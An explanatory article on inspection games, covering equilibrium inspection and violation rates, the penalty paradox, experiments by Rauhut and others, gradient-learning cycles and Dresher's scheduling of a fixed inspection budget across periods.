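# Inspection games: how often, when and how credibly to check someone who may cheat

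## What is an inspection game, and why must the inspector randomise?

An inspection game is a mathematical model of two parties with opposed interests. The inspector checks whether the inspectee follows a rule, but has too few resources to check everything. The inspectee is required to follow the rule but can gain from an undetected violation. The two may be a ticket controller and a tram passenger, an auditor and a company filing its accounts, or an international agency and a state that has signed a treaty. Game theorists use such models to work out how often and when an inspector should check, given that the inspectee will plan around any habits the inspector has.

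That last condition distinguishes inspection games from related problems. Avenhaus and Krieger (2020) point out in *Inspection Games over Time* that faults in quality control occur by accident and nobody hides them. A destroyer hunting a submarine does face a strategic adversary, but the submarine breaks no agreement by escaping. An inspectee is both strategic and bound by a rule, and the inspector would much rather deter a violation than catch one.

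The field began with arms control. Dresher's *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (1962), written at RAND, an American research institute, models an inspector who may examine only a fixed number of items or events, such as products from an assembly line under a treaty limiting military output, or seismic tremors under a nuclear test ban. Avenhaus and Krieger call this multi-period model probably the first genuine inspection game in the open literature. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys later applications, including auditing, insurance and environmental surveillance.

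### Why no fixed plan holds

The simplest inspection game is played once. The inspectee chooses whether to comply or violate, and the inspector chooses whether to inspect, neither knowing the other's choice. Both receive zero if the inspectee complies and the inspector does not inspect. The other payoffs depend on five positive numbers. The inspectee gains g from an undetected violation and loses f if the inspector catches it. The inspector loses c whenever it inspects, whatever it finds. It loses L from an undetected violation, and h in addition to c from one it catches.

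The table gives the inspector's payoff first and the inspectee's second. The figures in brackets are for an example with g = 10, f = 40, c = 2, L = 25 and h = 5, in an arbitrary unit.

| | Inspectee complies | Inspectee violates |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector inspects | −c, 0 (−2, 0) | −c−h, −f (−7, −40) |
| Inspector does not inspect | 0, 0 (0, 0) | −L, g (−25, 10) |

If the inspector never inspects, the inspectee violates, since 10 beats 0. But if the inspectee is sure to violate, the inspector prefers to inspect and lose 7 instead of 25. If inspection is certain, the inspectee prefers to comply and get 0 instead of −40. Once the inspectee is sure to comply, the inspector loses 2 on every inspection for no benefit, so the inspector stops inspecting and the inspectee violates again. Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang (2013), in *Inspection and crime prevention*, describe the same cycle, in which one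 party wants to switch in each of the four outcomes, and that switch makes the other want to switch too.

In game theory terms, the game has no equilibrium in fixed plans. A Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash, is a pair of strategies in which neither party can gain by changing only its own strategy. In every cell of the table, at least one party would gain by switching, so the remaining option is for both to be unpredictable. A mixed strategy is a plan that chooses between actions at random with fixed probabilities, such as inspecting with probability 0.2 and otherwise staying at home. Rasmusen (2005), in the textbook chapter *Mixed and Continuous Strategies*, likens it to a rule about which dice to throw, whereas an ordinary strategy is a rule about which action to take.

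The circle depends on inspections costing something. If c were zero, the inspector could inspect every time and would have no reason to stop. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, models treaty verification without a cost of inspection. In that model the inspected state complies if verification is likely enough to expose a violation, so the inspector doesn't need to randomise. The circle also needs L to be larger than c + h. Otherwise the inspector would rather suffer a violation than look for it, and the inspectee could violate at will.

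### Solving the game

Let p be the probability that the inspector inspects. An inspectee that violates gets away with it with probability 1 − p and gains g, and with probability p it loses f. Its expected payoff is (1 − p)g − pf, against 0 for complying. The two are equal when

p* = g/(g + f).

This value is the deterrence threshold, the inspection probability at which the inspectee is indifferent between complying and violating. In the example it is 10/50, or 0.2. If the inspector inspects with probability 0.15, the inspectee gains 2.5 on average by violating, so it will certainly violate. At 0.25 it loses 2.5 on average by violating, so it will certainly comply. Either way the cycle starts again, because the inspector would respond to certain violation by always inspecting and to certain compliance by never inspecting. The inspectee is willing to randomise between complying and violating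 only when the inspection probability is exactly 0.2.

Now let q be the probability that the inspectee violates. An inspector who inspects pays c for certain and a further h if there is a violation to find, so it expects −c − qh. An inspector who stays at home expects −qL. These are equal when

q* = c/(L − h),

which in the example is 2/20, or 0.1. With violations rarer than that, say 0.05, an inspection costs 2.25 on average while doing nothing costs 1.25, and the inspector stays at home. At 0.2 the figures are 3 and 5, and it always inspects.

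The pair p* = 0.2 and q* = 0.1 is therefore an equilibrium. It is also the only one, because von Stengel (2016) shows in *Recursive Inspection Games* that any game of this size has a unique equilibrium when the two parties' preferences cycle in this way. The inspectee's expected payoff is 0, the same as it would get by acting honestly. The inspector's expected payoff is −q*L = −cL/(L − h) = −2.5.

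Most of the inspector's expected loss of 2.5 per occasion comes from violations it never sees, even though it is inspecting as well as it can against this opponent. Over a hundred such occasions, one would expect 72 with neither a violation nor an inspection, 18 inspections of a compliant inspectee, 8 undetected violations and 2 violations that the inspector catches. The undetected violations account for 200 of the total loss of 250, the inspections of a compliant inspectee for 36 and the caught violations for 14.

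The inspector's probability p* depends only on the inspectee's stakes, g and f, while the violation rate q* depends only on the inspector's stakes, c, L and h. Rasmusen, who finds the same pattern in a game between a government and a pauper, calls it "a bit strange". It arises because an inspector will randomise only if inspecting and not inspecting are equally good for it, and only the inspectee's violation rate can make them so. The inspector's costs therefore determine the violation rate, and by the same reasoning the inspectee's temptation determines the inspection rate. If inspections become twice as expensive, the violation rate doubles in equilibrium and the inspection rate stays the same. A heavier fine lowers the inspection rate and leaves the violation rate unchanged, a result that has prompted considerable argument and some experiments.

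Avenhaus applied this reasoning to ticket checks on public transport in Munich. A passenger without a ticket saves the fare if no controller checks, and pays a fine instead of the fare if one does. The gain is thus the fare and the loss is the fine minus the fare, so p* is the fare divided by the fine. If the fine were twenty times the fare, the controllers should check one trip in twenty. In equilibrium, the share of passengers who dodge the fare equals the cost of a check divided by the fine, so the fines should exactly pay for the controllers.

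In Munich, the city treasurer complained in 1997 that the controllers brought in only about half of what they cost, although according to Avenhaus the figures roughly satisfied the formula for how often to check. He suggests that the checks were not truly random, since habitual dodgers often recognise the controllers before being checked, and that passengers differ in how often, when and how long they travel. Both explanations are plausible. But the model leaves out morals, and a city with more honest passengers than it predicts would have the same shortfall, so the Munich figures are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

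### What the randomness means

An inspector can carry out a mixed strategy literally, by choosing at random whom or when to check. Rasmusen mentions that the American tax authority picks returns to audit at random, and that telephone companies listen in on their operators at random to check that they are polite. It is harder to imagine an inspectee rolling a die to decide whether to cheat. One way to resolve this is to interpret q* as the share of a population that violates. If many inspectees face the same inspector and the same stakes, an equilibrium in which each violates with probability 0.1 is equivalent, for the inspector, to one in which a tenth of them always violate and the rest never do.

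Rasmusen is more troubled by another objection, that each party in a mixed equilibrium is indifferent between its actions, so its own payoffs give it no reason to keep to the required probabilities. An inspector facing a violation rate of 0.1 loses 2.5 on average whether it inspects always, never or one time in five. But if it starts inspecting more or less often than one time in five and the inspectee notices, the equilibrium collapses.

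Much of the theory therefore depends on whether the inspector can commit, meaning bind itself to announced inspection probabilities before the inspectee acts. This is also called inspector leadership. Economists call a game with such commitment a Stackelberg game, after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who took a model in which firms choose their output simultaneously and had one firm move first. Neither player commits in the game solved above, and an inspector who can commit does better than −2.5.

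### Why a caught violation is still a loss

In a zero-sum game, one party's gain always equals the other's loss. Chess is zero-sum, and so were early inspection games, including Dresher's. In these models, an inspector that catches a violator gains as much as the violator loses.

In the running example, by contrast, the inspectee loses 40 and the inspector loses 7 when the inspector catches a violation, and both would have preferred compliance. Von Stengel, who traces this assumption to 1966 work by the game theorist Michael Maschler, explains that a caught violation means the inspection regime has failed. An agency that finds a state diverting nuclear material has done its job, but it must now deal with a state that was trying to build a bomb. For arms control, Avenhaus likewise ranks a detected violation below compliance but above an undetected violation, because the inspector's highest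 priority is to deter.

In the example, raising h from 0 to 5 raises the violation rate from 0.08 to 0.1 and the inspector's loss from 2 to 2.5. The more unpleasant it is to find a violation, the less an inspector wants to look, so violations must be more frequent to make inspection worthwhile. The inspection probability stays at 0.2 in both cases.

Some inspectors gain from catching a violator. The Munich transport company earns more from a passenger who pays the fine than from one who pays the fare, which amounts to a negative h. Apart from the cost of the check, the company gains what the passenger loses, so the game is nearly zero-sum. So is the small numerical example in *Inspection games in a mean field setting* (Kolokoltsov and Yang, 2015), where the inspector gains 1 from a caught violation and the violator loses 1. The zero-sum form also suits problems in which the analyst assumes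 a violation will occur and asks only how long it will stay hidden, since each day of delay helps the violator as much as it hurts the inspector. According to Avenhaus and Krieger, the form is no longer adequate when the question is whether the inspectee can be deterred at all, or when an inspection may accuse an innocent party, which harms both sides.

### What the model takes for granted

The model assumes that each party knows the other's payoffs. This is a strong requirement for the inspector, because p* depends on the inspectee's temptation, g, which an outsider can only estimate, and a modest error can undo deterrence completely. Suppose the inspector believes that g is 10 and inspects at a rate of 0.2, but g is really 15. The true threshold is 15/55, or about 0.27. A violation then brings the inspectee 4 on average, so it will violate every time. An inspector unsure of g therefore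 has good reason to inspect somewhat more than its best estimate suggests.

The inspectee is also rational in the narrow sense that it compares expected payoffs and has no scruples, habits or lapses of memory. Avenhaus reports that adding passengers who have left their monthly ticket at home changes little in the model. Kolokoltsov and colleagues replace the calculating inspectee with people who copy whoever seems to be doing better, and whose readiness to break the law is affected by social norms.

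Arms-control officials have raised a different complaint, that analysts insult a state by supposing it might break a treaty it has ratified. Avenhaus replies that analysts cannot show that compliance is an equilibrium without working out what the state would get by breaking the treaty. This seems right, since they can calculate the payoff from cheating without predicting that anyone will cheat.

Finally, an inspection in this game always reveals the truth. Kolokoltsov and colleagues relax this by letting an inspection catch a violation only with probability λ. If a violator whom the inspection misses keeps its gain, the inspection probability that leaves the inspectee indifferent becomes

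g/(λ(g + f)),

which is the old threshold divided by λ. In the example, inspections that catch four violations in five would have to take place with probability 0.25 instead of 0.2. If they caught fewer than one in five, the formula would call for a probability above 1, which is impossible, and even an inspector who looked every time could not deter the violation.

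## What do heavier fines and bigger rewards change, and do people behave as predicted?

In equilibrium, a heavier fine reduces inspections but doesn't prevent violations. Suppose the fine in the running example doubles from 40 to 80. The inspection rate, which equals the deterrence threshold g/(g + f), falls from 10/50 to 10/90, or from 0.2 to about 0.11. The violation rate c/(L − h) doesn't depend on the fine, so it stays at 0.1. This result is often called the penalty paradox.

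At the old inspection rate of 0.2, an inspectee who violates used to break even but now loses 8 on average, so the inspectee stops violating. The inspector then finds nothing and inspects less often. Once the inspection rate falls below 0.11, violating becomes worthwhile again and violations return to their old level.

The inspector gains nothing from the heavier fine either. Over a hundred occasions it now makes 11 inspections instead of 20, catches one violation instead of two and misses about nine instead of eight. It loses about 22 less on inspections and on dealing with caught violations, but 22 more on missed violations, so its total loss is still 250.

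### The quarrel over fixed odds

Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, uses this result to criticize a common way of thinking about crime. He compares deciding whether to stay at home when rain is likely and you have no umbrella with deciding whether to speed when the police may be patrolling. The police respond to how many people speed, but the chance of rain doesn't depend on who carries an umbrella. Tsebelis calls treating the second decision like the first the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, because it treats the driver as if he were alone on an island, facing only nature.

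Gary Becker's 1968 theory, the standard economic theory of crime, treats the odds as fixed in this way. *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) describes Becker's offender as weighing the gain from a crime against the punishment multiplied by a fixed probability of detection. For an inspectee who faces a fixed inspection rate of 0.15, violating is worth 2.5 on average when the fine is 40 and −3.5 when it is 80, so the heavier fine deters. Tsebelis accepts this arithmetic but denies that the inspection rate will stay at 0.15.

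The choice between Becker's analysis and Tsebelis's depends on whether the inspection rate can change. If a transport company employs the same number of controllers whatever the level of fare-dodging, its passengers face fixed odds of being checked, and Becker's analysis applies. It also applies when an inspector has committed itself to a rate in advance. If the inspector can redirect its staff as soon as they stop finding violations, Tsebelis's model is better.

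The effect of a fine also depends on who receives it. In the model of Kolokoltsov and colleagues, the inspector keeps the fine, and a heavier one lowers both the inspection rate and the violation rate. If the inspector in the running example kept the fine, the violation rate would be c/(L − h + f), which is 0.033 with a fine of 40 and 0.02 with a fine of 80. A heavier penalty can also raise the violation rate if it leads to longer court cases, because these increase h, the inspector's additional loss from a caught violation. The paradox holds strictly only for penalties that don't change the inspector's payoffs.

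Rewarding the inspector, by contrast, reduces violations without changing how often it inspects. If a third party, such as a ministry, pays the inspector 20 for every violation it catches, the violation rate halves to 2/40, or 0.05, while the inspection rate stays at 0.2. The inspectee has to violate less often because the better-paid inspector would otherwise inspect all the time.

A bonus for an inspectee who passes an inspection has the same effect on the inspectee as a heavier fine, so it lowers the inspection rate. If the inspector has to pay the bonus, every inspection of an honest inspectee becomes more expensive, and violations rise. A bonus of 2 would raise the violation rate from 0.1 to 4/22, or about 0.18. The model therefore predicts more idleness when an employer pays staff a bonus for being found at work.

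Field studies haven't settled whether punishment affects crime. Rauhut and Junker cite several that find no effect, including a 2003 review of research on sentence severity by Doob and Webster, and several others that find one. Tsebelis would predict a null result, but it would also appear if offenders didn't know what the sentences were.

### Repeated dealings and cautious players

The simple game is played once between strangers, but an inspector and an inspectee often meet again. In a 1990 exchange between Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis, which Rauhut and Junker summarise, Bianco proposed that the two could agree that the inspectee won't offend as long as the inspector doesn't inspect. Both would be better off, and Bianco argued that heavier penalties reduce the amount of repetition needed to sustain the deal, so penalties would deter crime after all.

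In the running example, though, this deal fails because the inspectee has nothing to lose by breaking it. It can gain 10 today by violating while nobody is inspecting. Keeping the deal gives it 0, and no later retaliation can push its payoff below 0, because it can always comply. In *Discretionary Sanctions and Rewards in the Repeated Inspection Game*, Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues (2015) find the same obstacle between an employer and an employee, and a way to overcome it. The employer never inspects, and the employee is allowed to shirk in every nth round. If the employee shirks in any other round, or the employer ever inspects, both play the mixed equilibrium from then on.

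In the running example, suppose that after each occasion there is a 95 per cent chance of another. The inspectee will then keep to a deal that lets it violate on every fourteenth occasion. It would break a deal that allowed a violation only on every fifteenth, because the permitted violation would be too far off to be worth waiting for. Under the first deal, violations fall from 10 per cent to about 7 per cent and inspections stop. With a 99 per cent chance of another occasion, the inspectee will keep to a deal that allows only one violation in 69. The size of the fine does not affect these results, because the inspectee's fallback is worth 0 whatever the fine. Bianco's claim about heavier penalties would hold only with different payoffs.

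The deal also requires the inspector to find out about violations it didn't inspect for, because otherwise it couldn't tell that the inspectee had broken the agreement. An employer who sees the month's output may be able to do this, but a safeguards agency looking for hidden material may not. Tsebelis also objected, and Rauhut and Junker agree, that such understandings are plausible only in small towns, where a few police officers deal with a few inhabitants.

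Another objection is that the players may not know each other's payoffs. In 1993, Holler raised the possibility that they might then use a maximin strategy, which has the best worst-case payoff and depends only on a player's own payoffs.

A maximin inspectee in the running example complies, since complying guarantees 0 and violating could cost 40. The size of the fine affects its behavior if a third party pays an honest inspectee 5 for passing an inspection. An inspectee who violates with probability q then gets 5(1 − q) − 40q on average if the inspector comes and 10q if it doesn't. The lower of these two averages is highest when they are equal, at q = 5/55, or about 0.09. With a fine of 80, the inspectee violates less often, at q = 5/95, or about 0.05.

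The inspectee gives up nothing by being this cautious. With the lower fine, it is guaranteed an average of 0.91, exactly what it would get in the mixed equilibrium. Someone unsure of the inspector's payoffs has little apparent reason to do anything else, and for such people the paradox disappears.

### What people did in the laboratory

Experimenters can set the payoffs themselves and change only the penalty. Rauhut (2009), in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, and Rauhut and Junker both report what is evidently the same experiment, with 196 subjects at the University of Leipzig. Subjects first earned money in a quiz. The computer then made half of them inspectees and half inspectors for 30 rounds, forming new groups of two inspectees and two inspectors each round. Each inspectee could steal from the other, in which case the thief gained 5 points and the victim lost 10. Each inspector could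 pay 5 points to check one inspectee and received 10 points for catching a thief.

A thief who was caught kept the 5 points but paid a penalty of 6 points in one half of the experiment and 25 in the other. About half of the subjects faced the low penalty first. Raising the penalty should lower the equilibrium inspection rate from 5/6 (83 per cent) to 5/25 (20 per cent) and leave the theft rate at 50 per cent. The table shows the range covered by the middle half of the 15 rounds in each condition.

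| Penalty | Theft, predicted | Theft, observed | Inspection, predicted | Inspection, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, played first | 50% | 54–66% | 83% | 48–56% |
| Low, played second | 50% | 64–72% | 83% | 54–64% |
| High, played second | 50% | 33–46% | 20% | 31–40% |
| High, played first | 50% | 44–52% | 20% | 42–56% |

Inspectors inspected less when the penalty was high, as game theory predicts but a simple theory of deterrence does not. The drop was far smaller than predicted, though, and theft also fell, which should not happen in equilibrium. The penalty affected theft more than it affected inspection.

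The subjects reacted in the right direction, but too weakly. In the group that began with the low penalty, inspectors checked about 52 per cent of the time during the low-penalty half. Theft then gained an inspectee about 2 points on average, so anyone maximising their expected points would have stolen every time, but inspectees stole about 60 per cent of the time. After the penalty rose, inspectors checked about 36 per cent of the time and theft lost an inspectee about 4 points on average, but inspectees still stole about 40 per cent of the time.

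Rauhut and Junker explain this with simulated players whose decisions are partly random. Randomness moves the theft and inspection rates towards 50 per cent. With the low penalty, it lowers the inspection rate from 83 per cent, which makes theft profitable and more frequent. With the high penalty, it keeps the inspection rate above 20 per cent, which makes theft unprofitable and less frequent. The high penalty therefore deters theft because inspectors don't cut inspections enough to offset it. The simulations matched the data when chance and calculation had about equal weight in each decision.

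The evidence for this attractive explanation is thin. Rauhut and Junker chose how much weight to give chance so as to fit the results, and they acknowledge that the simulated rates depend on the kind of randomness they assumed. Slow learning could produce a similar pattern over 15 rounds, and Rauhut concludes from the data that people learn only slowly in this game.

Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, tested the other half of the theory with 200 subjects and a similar design. The theory predicts that bigger rewards for successful inspectors will reduce crime without changing the inspection rate. Crime did fall, but inspectors also inspected more. In the two experiments, each side responded to the other's incentives, as predicted, but also to its own, which should have no effect in equilibrium.

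Nosenzo and colleagues studied a game that the same employer and employee played repeatedly, for an uncertain number of rounds. The employee could work or shirk, and automatically lost the wage if the employer inspected and found shirking. In the single-round equilibrium, the employer inspects 75 per cent of the time and the employee shirks 75 per cent of the time.

Employers inspected in 70 per cent of rounds, close to the prediction, while employees shirked in only 46 per cent. At that inspection rate, shirking earned employees an average of 21 points and working earned 20, so they lost little by working. Employers lost more by inspecting, because with so little shirking an inspection left them about 6 points worse off in that round than not inspecting. Perhaps they were inspecting to encourage employees to work in later rounds, but they had clearly not reached the arrangement in which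 the employer never inspects.

In other versions the employer could add a discretionary bonus or fine. Each point the employer spent, up to five, raised or lowered the employee's earnings by three points. In a single round a selfish employer would spend nothing on either, so neither should make a difference. When employers could use them only after an inspection, bonuses and fines both reduced shirking to 29 per cent. Fines did so with fewer inspections, but employers kept all the gains, whereas with bonuses they shared the gains with employees.

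When employers could use either bonuses or fines without inspecting, bonuses reduced shirking to 15 per cent and fines worked no better than before. Employers who could use both relied mainly on bonuses. The calculation in which a bonus encourages idleness therefore seems a poor guide to lasting relationships. It assumes that the employer pays only after an inspection and that nothing carries over to the next round, and neither assumption held in the most successful version.

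In *Opening the Black Box*, Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach (2026) report a more recent experiment on what offenders believe about the inspector. They had 675 people play a single round online in groups of three. One member could take 1,500 points meant for the German Red Cross, knowing the sanction but not the probability of detection. Another member chose that probability, from 25 to 85 per cent, after seeing the sanction. Depending on the version, the sanction came from the third member, the member who chose the detection probability, or a random draw.

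When a person had chosen the sanction, higher sanctions went with higher detection probabilities, the opposite of what the penalty paradox predicts. When the sanction was random, there was no such relationship. The experiment does not directly test the mixed equilibrium, because the players moved in sequence and the player who paid for detection earned nothing by catching anyone. A selfish player in that role would always have chosen a detection probability of 25 per cent. There is also little evidence about the highest sanction, because only four groups in the two versions with deliberate sanctions ended up with it.

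The experimenters paid potential takers for correctly guessing the probability of detection at each possible sanction. On average, the guesses hardly changed with the sanction. About a third of the 225 potential takers expected more detection when sanctions were higher, about a third expected less, and the rest expected no change or showed no clear pattern. Yet people took less often when the sanction was higher. They behaved much as Becker assumed, responding to the sanction without expecting the probability of detection to change with it. Such people would have to learn from experience that inspections had become rarer before the paradox could appear.

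### Why learning can go round in circles

That kind of learning may never reach the equilibrium. In the running example, violating is worth 10 − 50p more than complying, where p is the inspection rate. Inspecting is worth 20q − 2 more than staying at home, where q is the violation rate. Suppose each party does more of whatever currently gives it the higher payoff, at a speed proportional to the difference in payoffs, without calculating an equilibrium. Economists and computer scientists call this gradient learning.

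If the inspection rate starts at its equilibrium value of 0.2 and the violation rate starts somewhat above its own, at 0.15, an inspection is worth 1 more than staying at home, so inspections increase. As soon as the inspection rate passes 0.2, violating loses money and violations begin to fall. By the time they are down to 0.1, the inspection rate has reached 0.23, so violating still loses money and violations keep falling.

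Once the violation rate falls below 0.1, inspections are no longer worth their cost, and the inspector starts to cut back. Violations reach their lowest point, 0.05, when the inspection rate is back down to 0.2. The inspector still finds too few violations to justify the cost and keeps cutting, which makes violating profitable again. Violations climb back to 0.1 while inspections fall to 0.17, then to 0.15 as inspections recover to 0.2. Both rates are then back where they started, and the cycle repeats.

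Neither party ever gets closer to the equilibrium, because the quantity

20(q − 0.1)² + 50(p − 0.2)²

stays constant throughout. Violations fall at a speed of 50(p − 0.2) and inspections rise at a speed of 20(q − 0.1), so whatever one term gains the other loses. The two rates therefore trace an ellipse around the equilibrium. Their averages over a full circuit are exactly the equilibrium rates. The violation rate ends each circuit where it began, so the gains and losses from violating must cancel out, and that requires an average inspection rate of 0.2. The same argument for the inspector gives an average violation rate of 0.1.

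Real learners adjust in steps, which makes the cycles widen. Each party responds to a situation that the other is already changing, so both overshoot. If each changes its rate of inspection or violation by a thousandth of the current gain or loss at every step, one cycle takes about 200 steps and ends about a tenth further from the equilibrium than it began. The cycles keep widening until one of the rates reaches a limit, such as zero violations.

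In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe the same kind of game between two AI models in training, one answering questions and the other auditing the answers. They note that the game's mixed equilibrium is generally not a stable attractor. Rauhut and Junker found cycles with a different learning rule. Their simulated players remembered how often the other side had stolen or inspected and chose the best reply to that average. With no randomness in the decisions, theft and inspection swung widely around the equilibrium rates, although their long-run averages matched them. Adding some randomness quickly damped the swings but moved the averages away from the equilibrium.

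When inspections and violations cycle, doubling the fine stops violations at first, and they return only once inspections have become rare enough. Crime measured soon after the increase would therefore suggest that heavier fines deter, while an average over many years would show no effect. This could explain some of the disagreement among field studies, but confirming it would require knowing how quickly the inspectors in each study reacted.

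The speed of that reaction also affects whether there is a cycle at all. In the model of Kolokoltsov and Yang, the inspector observes the level of crime at every moment and immediately spends more when there is more crime. Suppose this inspector faces inspectees who gradually copy whichever neighbours are doing better. When crime is above its equilibrium level, inspections are frequent enough to make violating unprofitable, so crime falls, and when it is below that level, inspections are rare enough for crime to rise. Crime settles at the equilibrium level without overshooting because the inspector never acts on old information.

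## How should a fixed number of inspections be spread over many periods?

Many inspectors cannot add inspections when violations rise, because a treaty or an annual staffing plan limits the number of visits. They have an inspection budget, which is a fixed number of inspections available over a given number of periods. The cost of a visit does not affect their decisions, because the visits are already paid for and leaving one unused saves nothing. The difficulty is deciding when to inspect, because an inspectee who sees each visit can count them and wait to cheat until none are left.

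Dresher analysed this problem in his 1962 paper. There are n periods, and the inspector can inspect in m of them. The inspectee intends to violate at most once, and in each period the two parties act at the same time. An inspection always catches a violation in the same period but cannot uncover an earlier one, whereas in games about detection time it can. After each period, the inspectee knows whether the inspector came.

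The game is zero-sum, so the inspectee's payoffs are enough to describe it. They are measured in units of g, the gain from an undetected violation. The inspectee gets 1 if its violation succeeds, −b if the inspector catches it violating and 0 if it never violates, where b is the penalty f divided by g. Dresher set b to 1, so that the penalty equals the gain. In the running example b is 4.

### Working backwards from the last period

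Suppose there are four periods and one inspection, and b is 1. Once the inspector has no inspections left, the inspectee can violate safely and gains 1. If the inspector has as many inspections as periods left, it can inspect every time, so the inspectee complies and gets 0.

With two periods to go and the inspection unused, the inspectee's payoffs are as follows.

| | Inspectee complies now | Inspectee violates now |
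|---|---|---|
| Inspector inspects now | 1 | −1 |
| Inspector does not inspect now | 0 | 1 |

The 1 in the top left corner is what the inspectee gets by violating in the last period, after the inspector has used its only visit. The 0 below it is what the inspectee gets if the inspector has saved the visit for that period.

This is a two-by-two game of the kind solved earlier, and again it has no equilibrium in fixed plans. If the inspector inspects with probability p, complying now is worth p to the inspectee and violating now is worth 1 − 2p. Both are worth 1/3 when p is 1/3.

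In the table for three periods, that value replaces the 0. Complying now is then worth p + (1 − p)/3, which equals 1 − 2p when p is 1/4, so the inspectee's expected gain is 1/2. Putting 1/2 into the table for four periods gives p = 1/5 and an expected gain of 3/5.

The inspector should therefore inspect in the first period with probability 1/5. If it has not yet used its inspection, it should inspect in the second period with probability 1/4, in the third with probability 1/3 and in the fourth for certain. The overall chance of an inspection is 1/5 in each of the first three periods and 2/5 in the last.

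The next table shows that the inspectee cannot do better by choosing when to violate. In each row it complies until the given period and then violates, except that in period 4 it violates only if the visit has already taken place.

| Period of violation | Chance that the visit is already over | Expected gain if it is not over | Overall expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4/5 − 1/5 = 3/5 | 3/5 |
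| 2 | 1/5 | 3/4 − 1/4 = 1/2 | 1/5 + 4/5 × 1/2 = 3/5 |
| 3 | 2/5 | 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 | 2/5 + 3/5 × 1/3 = 3/5 |
| 4 | 3/5 | 0 | 3/5 |

The inspectee randomises too. While the visit is still to come, it violates with probability 1/5 in the first period, 1/4 in the second and 1/3 in the third, and it complies in the fourth. Overall, the inspectee violates undetected 72 per cent of the time, the inspector catches it 12 per cent of the time, and it never violates in the remaining 16 per cent.

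Höpfinger dropped the zero-sum assumption in 1971, and Avenhaus and Krieger describe this version of the game in full. As in the single-period game, the inspector's schedule stays the same but the inspectee violates more. If a caught violation is a fifth as bad for the inspector as a missed one, as in the running example, the three violation probabilities rise from 0.20, 0.25 and 0.33 to about 0.26, 0.36 and 0.56.

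### The general solution

Von Stengel gives formulas for any number of periods and inspections. Let n be the number of periods left, m the number of inspections left, and C(n, i) the number of ways to choose i periods out of n. Define

s(n, m) = C(n, 0)bᵐ + C(n, 1)bᵐ⁻¹ + … + C(n, m).

As long as there are some inspections left but fewer than there are periods, the inspector inspects in the next period with probability

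p(n, m) = s(n − 1, m − 1)/s(n, m),

and the inspectee's expected gain, in units of g, is

V(n, m) = C(n − 1, m)/s(n, m).

In the four-period example, s(4, 1) = 1 + 4 = 5, s(3, 0) = 1 and C(3, 1) = 3, which gives 1/5 and 3/5 as before.

Working backward also keeps the calculation small. An inspector can place 20 inspections among 100 periods in more than 10²⁰ ways, but each decision depends only on how many periods and inspections are left, so solving about 2,000 two-by-two games is enough.

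With a single inspection, the formula gives a probability of 1/(n + b) for each period except the last, and (1 + b)/(n + b) for the last. A heavier penalty therefore makes an inspection in the last period more likely. In the running example, with b = 4 and four periods, the probabilities are 1/8 for each of the first three periods and 5/8 for the last.

That 1/8 is well below the deterrence threshold of 0.2, so in the single-period game the inspectee would violate at once. Here, doing so gives up the chance to wait for the visit to pass and then violate safely. Waiting is worth 3.75 in the original units, the same as violating in the first period (7/8 × 10 − 1/8 × 40 = 3.75).

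If there is no penalty, b is 0 and a caught inspectee loses only the opportunity to violate. The inspection probability is then m/n, the share of the remaining periods that the inspector can cover, and every set of m periods is equally likely. The last period gets no extra weight, because the inspectee faces no penalty for violating even when an inspection is certain.

### Several violations, and what the inspector need not know

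Dresher also solved the game for an inspectee who violates as often as it can. Von Stengel covers the cases in between, where the inspectee intends up to k violations, at most one per period, and each can bring a different reward. His example is a series of thefts of nuclear material, in which the last theft is worth the most because it completes a bomb. If the inspector catches a violation, the game ends, but the inspectee keeps the rewards from earlier violations. The penalty is always b times the reward the inspectee was trying to get.

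The expected gain is now a sum with one term for each intended violation, divided by s(n, m). The reward for the first violation is multiplied by C(n − 1, m), the second by C(n − 2, m), and so on. With four periods, one inspection and b = 1, two violations with a reward of 1 each are worth (3 + 2)/5 = 1. If the reward for the second is 5 instead, the two are worth (3 + 10)/5 = 2.6. With rewards of 1 each, a third violation raises the total to 6/5, but a fourth would add nothing, because an inspectee who violated in every period would certainly be inspected during a violation.

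The formula for the inspection probability includes neither these rewards nor the number of intended violations. Dresher published the values of his two games but not the inspection probabilities. Von Stengel remarks that if Dresher had calculated them, he would probably have noticed that they were the same in both games.

The backward method treats each period as a small separate game, which assumes that both parties know what has happened so far. But an inspector who stayed away normally cannot tell whether a violation took place. With one intended violation, the inspector doesn't need to know. If the violation has already succeeded, the inspectee has nothing further to hide and the inspector's actions no longer matter, so the inspector can always act as if the violation were still to come. With several intended violations, the inspector doesn't need to know either, because the best schedule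 is the same whether or not one has already succeeded. Von Stengel found no intuitive reason why the schedule stays the same and regards the algebraic proof as the best available explanation.

The result depends on penalties being proportional to gains. Suppose there are two periods and one inspection left, and the inspectee has at least one more violation in mind. The inspector should then inspect now with probability

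1/(2 + penalty/reward).

If the next theft brings 1 and the penalty is 1, the inspector inspects with probability 1/3. If the penalty stays at 1 but the second theft brings 5, an inspector who knew that the first theft had succeeded would inspect with probability 1/2.2, or about 0.45. An inspector who doesn't know whether it succeeded has to choose between 0.33 and 0.45, and the backward method no longer gives an answer. Von Stengel proves that only proportional penalties avoid this problem in his game.

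He considers such penalties justifiable, since the inspectee at least knows what is at stake. But many real sanctions, such as losing a licence, are the same whether the violation was small or large. For these sanctions, the inspector's records of unexplained losses would affect the best schedule.

### When the budget visibly runs out

In the four-period example, the inspectee can expect to gain 3/5 without risk. It complies until the inspector has come, then violates if any period is left. Its expected gain is the probability that the visit comes before the last period. Similarly, for larger inspection budgets with one intended violation, V(n, m) is the probability that the inspector uses up its inspections before the last period.

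Avenhaus and Krieger point out that the inspector therefore has no strategy that completely deters the inspectee. With a single inspection, if there is any chance of a visit before the last period, the inspectee can wait for it and then cheat, which brings a positive expected gain at no risk. If the inspector always saves the visit for the last period, the inspectee can cheat safely in earlier periods. Committing to the schedule in advance benefits the inspector considerably, but even then the inspectee complies only while inspections remain.

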